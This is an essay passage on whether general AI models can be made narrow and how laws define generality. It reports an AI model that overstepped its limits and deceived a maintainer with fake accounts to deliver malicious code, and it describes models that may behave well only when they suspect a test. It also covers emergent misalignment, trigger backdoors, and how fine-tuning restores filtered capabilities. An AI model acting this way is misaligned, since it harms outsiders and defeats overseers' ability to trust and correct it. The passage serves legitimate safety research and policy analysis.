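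Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, when asked directly, Mythos 5 often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed the maintainer was simulated, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly bad arguments they found pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. They suspect training had favoured reasoning that lets a task go ahead, but didn't have the training records to check.

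Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same episode, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Its replays give a slightly different impression of how new information affects the model's behavior. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run, but in only 13% when Anthropic had edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that the developers were real, which Anthropic suggests reflects a kind of "momentum".

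The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because AISI intervened just before the malicious code went in, when the plan was already well advanced. The remaining difference may arise because Anthropic put the warning in the model's own reasoning, while AISI put it in a summary of facts. For someone trying to keep control of an agent, a warning early in the task is therefore much more useful than the same warning later.

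Anthropic and AISI disagree more about how to explain the improvement since then. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that both found newer Anthropic models much better behaved, and that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test. A broad model has read about safety tests, so the knowledge of its own situation that the loss-of-control argument requires also makes its good behaviour harder to interpret than that of a chess engine, which plays the same moves whether or not it is being tested.

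### Whether skill from outside the task mattered

The abilities needed to press a maintainer to approve code are just as useful in sales or politics. They include writing a plausible email, apologising for a mistake and knowing that hearing from a second person may reassure a busy volunteer. Pressing the maintainer arguably still belongs to cybersecurity, because human security testers sometimes trick employees into opening files or giving away passwords. AISI says that nobody instructed the model to deceive anyone.

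A specialised program that could only search software for flaws would have had nothing left to try in the same test after the permitted routes failed. Going through the maintainers required knowledge that such people existed, that their approval mattered and that someone might persuade them to give it. The outside skill therefore mattered because it gave the model more routes to the goal, including one through people.

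Breadth doesn't explain why Mythos 5 took that route. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which a security exercise had got stuck and attacking an outsider offered a way forward. All eight are broad models that can write a persuasive email, but their behaviour varied greatly.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason its reasoning gave in other runs |
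|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

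Some of these figures should be read with caution. Opus 4.8's rate might have been higher if it hadn't often run out of room to work before finishing. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Even so, differences in breadth can hardly explain a spread from 0% to 60% among models like these. Differences in training, persistence and how the models interpreted the situation are much more plausible explanations.

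The last column is the most useful for judging what breadth adds. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because of practical obstacles such as a blocked email connection or a sign-up check. A model like that looks safe until it gets better at creating accounts or someone gives it an account. Skills outside hacking could therefore make it more dangerous without changing its goals or its score on a hacking test.

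The real attempt also failed because the model didn't perform well enough. It was persuasive enough to keep a conversation going, but it couldn't get the code past a careful maintainer and a suspicious stranger. Its knowledge of its own situation was uneven. It understood people well enough to try to manipulate them, yet it insisted, on poor evidence, that they weren't real. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires reasonable accuracy, but in this case the error made the model more dangerous because it gave the model an excuse to continue.

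Removing the social skill would have closed this particular route. But a model uses much the same skill to answer a customer's complaint or explain a bug to a colleague, and companies pay for both.

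## Whether a general model can be made narrow

Many safety proposals assume that a developer can keep the abilities customers pay for and remove the dangerous ones. Developers can limit what a product will answer, leave subjects out of the training data, remove parts of a trained network, or train it further on a single task. These methods work fairly well for facts, much less well for skills, and least reliably for general tendencies, such as whether a model acts in its users' interests.

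### Restricting use

Suppose an airline builds a booking helper on a general model. A system prompt (instructions that come before every conversation) tells the model to discuss only flights, and a separate filter blocks messages about anything else. A passenger who asks for a computer program gets a refusal. But one who asks for a script to sort her flight options by price may well get it, because the request is about flights. An airline engineer who asks the same model for a program without the system prompt will almost certainly get it. If the model's developer had kept all programming out of the training data, none of these people would get a working program, however they asked.

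The airline's product is narrow, although the model behind it is still general. Filtering is often good enough for an airline, which runs the helper through its own software, can read the logs and can fix gaps in the filter the same day. A filter doesn't help once the model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

Official tests of Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrate the difference between limits set by safeguards and limits set by ability. TechInformed reports that the testers switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models they used for comparison, although the public versions have them on, so those models' scores show what they can do rather than what customers can get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, but its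 ability limited what it achieved. NIST, the American standards agency, gives it 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject left out of its training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text with a part of biology removed. As a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used harmless facts that someone developing a biological weapon would also need. The public benchmark WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of these facts.

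The filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted topics. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through.

The strong version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 5%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

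The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, though still worse than the unfiltered model. Multiple choice is a poor test of knowledge here, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the original benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but they suspect that guessing tricks still work on some of the rest. They found no loss in common sense, reading, or general knowledge outside biology, but warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

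More importantly, the filtered models were substantially resistant to tampering, even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the kind of text they had missed for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the harmful subject.

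The barrier is still low in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. Suitable text is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably need rarer expertise. Filtering therefore wouldn't delay a government, but it protects best against people who have computing power and no experts, who may be most of the people worth worrying about.

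Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing facts. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a search tool could undo much of filtering's effect. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness, by giving a filtered model a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted researcher logs in.

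Later work suggests that filtering can be made stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, and the effect grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also adjusted the weights at intervals during training to make their model worse at predicting it. Bringing a model with a billion weights back to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Suppression trades off against performance on other text, though less so in larger models.

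These are small models, and medicine is only another stand-in. The evidence for specialised biological models is less clear. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left certain viruses out of the training data. Fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of the worrying abilities, but nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the lost ability came back.

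### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar on a model about 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both before the release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

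It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

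| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept 48 points of the uncut version's 57-point improvement over K3.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from advancing what freely available models can do. By its own count, the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. Maier credits the company for publishing the comparison, and it would be fair to ask other developers to do the same. But the model still succeeds four times out of five, so it hasn't lost the ability to hack.

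One possible reason is that Moonshot AI filtered only the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the model started with anything K3 had learned about security in its original training. But that earlier knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because K3 had the same original training and solved only a third of the tasks. Most of the rise came during the later stages, which Moonshot had filtered.

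The ability to write exploits more likely comes from ordinary coding. A programmer who fixes a crash has to work out which input causes it, then trace that input through the code to see how it puts the program's memory in the wrong state. Someone writing an attack does the same work, then arranges for the wrong state to be a useful one. A developer can remove every document that mentions exploits, but a coding assistant that hasn't learned to debug wouldn't sell. Moonshot's test also supplies the facts about each flaw, in the source code and the hint, so the model mostly has to contribute skill. In this respect the test resembles the supplied-passage test that the filtered biology models failed.

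The filter may also have missed some security material, or coding practice may have taught the model to use knowledge already in K3. Training a large model with no security text from the start would help separate these explanations, but it would be extremely expensive.

### Why narrow skills can need broad training

A developer who can't remove unwanted capabilities from a general model might prefer to build a narrow one, perhaps as one of the bounded services that Drexler proposed. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines the obstacles to building one, starting with the order in which networks learn.

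One experiment trained a network on an artificial puzzle based on parity, which is whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. Each example had 64 digits and four switches that determined which digits mattered. Each switch stood for a fixed group of four digits, which the network had to learn. The answer was the parity of a single group when one switch was on, and the parity of all 16 digits when all four were on.

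Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four easy tasks and the hard one, and 27 of them learned the hard task within two billion examples, most of those within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none learned it.

Finding the right 16 digits directly is much harder than finding four, because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64 but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Getting close doesn't help either, since the parity of 15 of the right digits predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. A network that has learned the four small groups can skip this search, because the parity of the 16 digits is the parity of the four smaller answers. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, probably because the first layer could find the small answers and the second could combine them.

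The puzzle is contrived, as Michaud and colleagues say. Nobody knows how many useful skills have this structure, and a self-driving car can learn to drive without training on internet text. But other skills plausibly do have it. A model trained only on contracts, for example, would have to learn arithmetic, dates and much about ordinary life from documents that mostly don't explain them.

### Cutting a network down

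The alternative is to train broadly and then remove the unwanted skills. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, but nothing in normal training pushes a network to separate its skills that way. A network may also need to represent more things than it has neurons, in which case each neuron has to help represent many of them.

In a second version of the puzzle, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks and tried to keep only one. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this hurt the tasks they wanted, and deleted the least important neurons first, a method called pruning. The wanted skill recovered after a little retraining, but the unwanted one could often be partly recovered too. How entangled the two skills were depended on the random numbers at the start of training, so a developer couldn't count on pruning to remove one and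 keep the other.

Further training with a penalty on the weights worked better:

R(θ) = Σ √(Σ θ²)

θ stands for the weights. The inner sum runs over the weights of one neuron, and the outer sum runs over all neurons. A neuron with two weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. Without the square root, the pressure on a neuron would fade as its weights shrank. The square root keeps the pressure up, so neurons that don't help with the wanted task shrink to almost nothing. In the example the paper illustrates, pruning then removed the unwanted skill, and retraining couldn't bring it back.

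For language models, the results are about efficiency. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, by removing parts of it, then briefly retrained it on Python code. For a given final size and accuracy, this took far less data than training a Python model from scratch or using distillation, in which a new small model learns to imitate a large one. The comparison leaves out Llama's original training, so pruning has this advantage only for someone who already has a general model. After enough retraining, models with randomly chosen parts removed did as well as models that had lost the parts least relevant to Python.

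That last finding is bad news for anyone who hopes to find the "hacking neurons" and delete them. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test what their pruned language models could still do outside Python. So they have shown that pruning makes a smaller model that is good at Python, but not that the model is good *only* at Python. They suggest that the long-term prospects for making general models narrow depend on whether a model's generality comes from many separate abilities, which could be moved one by one, or from a single one, which couldn't.

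### Narrow training with broad effects

The most common way to specialise a model is to fine-tune it on examples of one job. This makes the model better at that job, but it can also change how the model behaves everywhere else.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model on a narrow task changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contain no opinions about people, politics or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous suggestions to a user who had only said "I'm bored". It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions about such subjects, while the original model never did. The rate was about 6% on a wider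 set of questions that the team had fixed in advance. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, reached about 5% on the eight questions after the same fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause misalignment in the control experiments, so training on code wasn't enough by itself. Insecure code wasn't enough either. When the user in the examples said that the flawed code was for a security class, the model learned to write much the same code but almost never gave misaligned answers. The original examples seem to have caused misalignment because they implied that the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

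In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and their answers made more sense than those of the models trained on code.

Researchers have since proposed several explanations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside the models that they linked to a "toxic persona", a kind of character that appeared in the original training text. Strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehavior. Training on a few hundred good examples repaired most of the damage.

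*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reviews several newer accounts. One is that fine-tuning releases harmful behaviour that safety training had only covered up. Another, from Soligo and colleagues (2026), is that being bad in general is easier to learn than being bad at one thing. A model that gives reckless advice only about money has to learn both to be reckless and to limit the recklessness to money, and the training examples never show that limit.

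Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by changing the training schedule. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several different schedules, but none produced a model that learned the task equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. In most of their tests, the better a model learned its narrow task, the worse it behaved in general. They also found some support for the idea of uncovered behaviour, since questions that the original model, which had not been trained for safety, handled badly tended to be the ones that went wrong after fine-tuning. But the average correlation was only about 0.3, which would account for roughly 9% of the variation, so other factors must also be involved.

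Their most uncomfortable result comes from fine-tuning models on answers to real chemistry questions from a public forum. The most upvoted answers made models misaligned too, though less than the most downvoted ones did. A company that trains a model on good material from its own field therefore can't assume that the model will stay aligned.

Reading through the training data won't always catch the problem either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model misaligned by training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers, and another model was trained on them. Even after the researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with nasty associations, such as 666, training on the rest could still make the second model misaligned. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' argument that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few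 documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

This undermines Khlaaf's plan to fix a domain and test only within it. If the hospital fine-tunes its model on discharge letters, testing it on 3,000 new letters can show whether the training had its intended effect, but not whether it changed anything else.

A small test can at least detect large side effects. If a model gives bad answers to 20% of unrelated questions, a test of 20 such questions will turn up at least one bad answer about 99% of the time. If the rate is 1%, a 95% chance of finding one requires about 300 questions, by the rule of three. The choice of questions also matters because the damage is uneven. Zhang and colleagues report average harmlessness scores that ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

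A harder case is a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained one to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular word. It gave misaligned answers when the word was present and seemed normal otherwise, so an assessor who didn't know the word could have asked thousands of unrelated questions and found nothing wrong.

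## How laws draw the line

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems by what they are used for, and the models underneath them by how general and powerful they are. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model to write discharge letters has to deal with both sets of rules, one for the letter-writing system and one for the underlying model.

The rules for systems depend mostly on what a system is used for, not on how broad it is. They ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, judging whether someone can repay a loan, or detecting disease as part of a medical device. The tumour detector would be high-risk although it does only one thing, while a chess program would face almost no requirements. An assistant with many uses is harder to classify because its developer hasn't chosen any one of them. Lawmakers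 added the rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the Act, and those rules apply to the developer however its customers use the model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the developer's basic duties, which began in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal didn't change the definition of a general-purpose model.

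### "Significant generality"

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. It doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how different two tasks must be to count as distinct.

The Commission tried to make this more concrete in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines' "indicative criterion", a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

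- Its training used more than 10^23 FLOP.
- It can generate language (as text or audio), or turn text into images or video.

The Commission says that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion weights trained on a large dataset. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so a model of that size would reach the line after about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion weights. Training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so at least one of them is below the line.

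The Commission first proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows by comparing the draft and final texts. The law firm Freshfields notes that the higher threshold covers fewer models. The meaning of "general" did not change between the two texts, so the tenfold difference gives some idea of how much room the Commission had for judgement.

The second condition is more useful for identifying breadth. A model that can write can, in principle, attempt anything a person can ask for in writing, whereas a model that outputs chess moves can only play chess. But the condition isn't enough by itself, because a model that only transcribes speech also generates text. The Commission therefore excludes models that meet the criterion but lack significant generality, and includes models that fall below the compute threshold but have it. The test still depends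 on "significant generality", the phrase that the criterion was meant to clarify, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) complains that the phrase remains undefined.

A second, higher line separates ordinary general-purpose models from those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the line or it becomes clear that it will, but can argue that the model is less capable than the Act presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the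 line as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Whether the hospital takes on the duties of a model developer also depends on compute. According to the Commission, it does so only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model, and even then it only has to document its changes. This spares small organisations a lot of paperwork they would struggle to complete. But fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which must have used a minute fraction of the original computing, was enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects. A compute test can therefore be a very poor guide to how much a modification changed the model.

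### Four models under the EU test

The table applies the Commission's criterion to four imaginary models.

| Model | Over 10^23 FLOP? | Generates language, images or video? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber, 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Not general-purpose |
| Large biology model that does many biological tasks, 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Depends on its design | Unclear |
| Small chat model, 5 × 10^22 FLOP | No | Yes | Probably general-purpose, if it is competent |
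| Frontier model, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk |

The transcriber is one of the Commission's examples. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) explains that the transcriber meets both conditions but still falls outside the definition, because it can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The same is true of a model that only turns text into speech. Some speech models do more than transcribe. OpenAI's Whisper also identifies the language and translates speech into English, though most people would still call it narrow. The guidelines don't specify at what point the model would become general-purpose if the developer added summaries, meeting minutes and answers to questions about a recording.

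The biology model is the hardest of the four to classify. Evo 2, a genome model, is a real example of roughly this kind. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb. That is well above the first line, but Evo 2 doesn't meet the indicative criterion because DNA sequences aren't language, images or video in the Commission's sense. It could still qualify through the exception for models with significant generality.

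Gipiškis and colleagues, who chose their terms to fit the Act, think a model can be general-purpose within one field. Their example is a biology model that solves chemical synthesis equations and writes treatment plans. The Act's wording supports them, since it requires distinct tasks but does not require distinct domains. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* reproduces the Commission's examples, which suggest otherwise. They exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically for weather patterns or physical systems. A weather model can forecast rain, wind, temperature and the paths of storms. If those count as one task, predicting the effects of mutations and designing genes might too.

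The definition probably covers a model that gives written answers to written questions, even if it can only answer questions about biology. A model whose inputs and outputs are all biological sequences is probably not covered, although a court could decide otherwise. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The answer matters most for this model because of how the Act defines systemic risk. The definition, which Uuk and colleagues quote, covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The Act's preamble lists lowering the barriers to developing biological weapons as one such risk. A specialised model could lower those barriers, but if it isn't general-purpose, the Commission can't designate it as posing systemic risk, however dangerous it is. The Act also exempts models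 that developers make solely for scientific research, which could exclude many biological tools altogether.

The small chat model raises the opposite problem. A model with a billion weights, trained on 9 trillion tokens, needs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is half the criterion. Yet it can chat, summarise, translate and write simple code, which looks to me like a wide range of distinct tasks. The dispute would be over whether it does them "competently", which the Act requires without specifying how well a model must perform. Bengio and colleagues' definition of general-purpose AI has no such requirement.

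Only the frontier model is easy to classify. Its developer could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but would have to argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, even though it is one of them. A model that led the field in 2024 may be far behind by now, so its developer could plausibly ask for the label to be removed, although the model is as capable as it was before. Publishing the weights doesn't help a developer avoid these duties, because open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation rules only if they have no systemic risk.

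### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, classifies AI models first by breadth and then by scale. A "foundation model" is one that was trained on a broad dataset, is designed to produce general outputs and can be adapted to many distinctive tasks. It becomes a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning, uses more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

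Under SB 53's breadth test, a protein model wouldn't be a frontier model even if somebody trained it with 10^27 operations. This matters little at the moment, since nobody trains specialised biology models at close to that scale. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making biological weapons, if that help contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. As in the EU, a specialised model could create a risk that the law counts as catastrophic without being covered by the law.

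The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 had no breadth test. It defined a frontier model as any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models made by distillation from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million, in an attempt to catch models that get their abilities from a big model without repeating its training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

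### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026, but it hasn't become law. The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and it requires breadth only as far as such a plan would need it.

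The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), proposed a wider ban. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The leading assistants already match people at many tasks in many fields, so that wording would arguably have banned broad AI that is on sale today. The later wording replaces "match" with "exceed" and "a broad range" with "most", which raises the threshold from roughly the level of today's products to somewhere above most definitions of AGI. It still doesn't specify which humans to compare the systems with.

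The bill has two further provisions, which use different tests. One would pause work on "advanced" systems, which Stan reports are those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The pause would not cover smaller models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar's hope for "medical breakthroughs" from AI work that could continue. However, the definition seems to depend only on compute, so work on a medical model that meets the threshold would also have to stop.

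The other provision would ban any system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and press reports describe five of them:

- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
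- modifying its own functions

None of these requires breadth. The drug-discovery model that proposed 40,000 potential poisons might count as helping to design chemical weapons. Under a literal reading, even Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, could be illegal if it misled the other players, though a court might well decide that bluffing in a board game couldn't lead to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, by contrast, proposes restricting only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

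The main criticism is that the bill would ban AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) bases this argument largely on the sponsors' words. In their September press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. The ban covers building, selling or possessing such a system. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and extend to people who break the rules recklessly.

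I find this criticism convincing as a reading of the bill. OpenAI has already rated one of its models Critical for hacking, and AISI watched Claude Mythos 5 use fake identities to deceive a programmer. If the list means what it appears to mean, having the most advanced models would already be a crime, so the pause would be almost redundant for them.

The sponsors don't seem to have answered the point directly. Casar said in September, before Reason's article, that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, but he was talking about the pause, not the list of traits. The sponsors might also reply that they intend to cover today's models. Casar called for an immediate ban on "AI systems too powerful to control" in a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which lists recent incidents in which companies had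 lost control of existing models. According to the statement, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model after removing the banned traits. Moonshot tried to remove its model's hacking ability, but the model still solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own test.

People who share the sponsors' worries have also objected to the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), a response to the early version, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a new AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill.

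*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a good case for banning precursors. It argues that a ban on whatever might cause human extinction is useless, since the law has to act before the harm. It points to nuclear treaties, which banned concrete precursors, and recommends crisp thresholds. The Sanders–Casar list targets precursors but does not set clear thresholds for them. "Deceiving humans," for example, is far less precise than a limit on enriched uranium. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, but Reason notes that the current bill uses that term once and never defines it.

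### Compute as a stand-in for breadth

The clearest number in any of these rules is the amount of computing used in training. The Commission presents this clarity as a benefit to developers, and describes the criteria as straightforward and technical on its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. A company can calculate its total from its own records, and a regulator can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. For example, 10,000 high-end chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, will do about 10^25 operations in a month.

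A developer also knows before training begins how much computing a model will take, because it has to plan and pay for that computing. The EU can therefore ask for notice as soon as a developer knows that it will cross the threshold. By contrast, a developer can't test how broad a model is until the model exists, and researchers disagree about how to do the test.

Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. LawAI, a legal think tank that commented on a draft report for California on frontier models, compares thresholds to speed limits. Nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour, but drivers and police still need a number. That is a fair defence of drawing a line somewhere on a scale, but it doesn't show that compute is a good measure of danger, as speed is for crashes.

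How well compute tracks breadth depends on the kind of model. Among language models that learn from a wide range of text, more compute has generally meant better scores on nearly everything, so it is a decent guide to breadth. It is no guide when comparing a language model with a chess engine. The chess model in the Commission's examples used 10^24 FLOP and only plays chess. Gato could perform 604 tasks, yet its largest version needed only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by the rule of thumb, less than a twentieth of the EU's line. The Commission's condition about types of output in effect picks out the models for which compute is a decent guide to breadth.

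Even within that group, the relationship changes as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and its reported results were close to those of the leading closed models at the time. The Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes that necessary, and LawAI also stresses the need for updates. Without them, better methods could let dangerous models fall below the threshold, and cheaper computing could push ordinary models above it.

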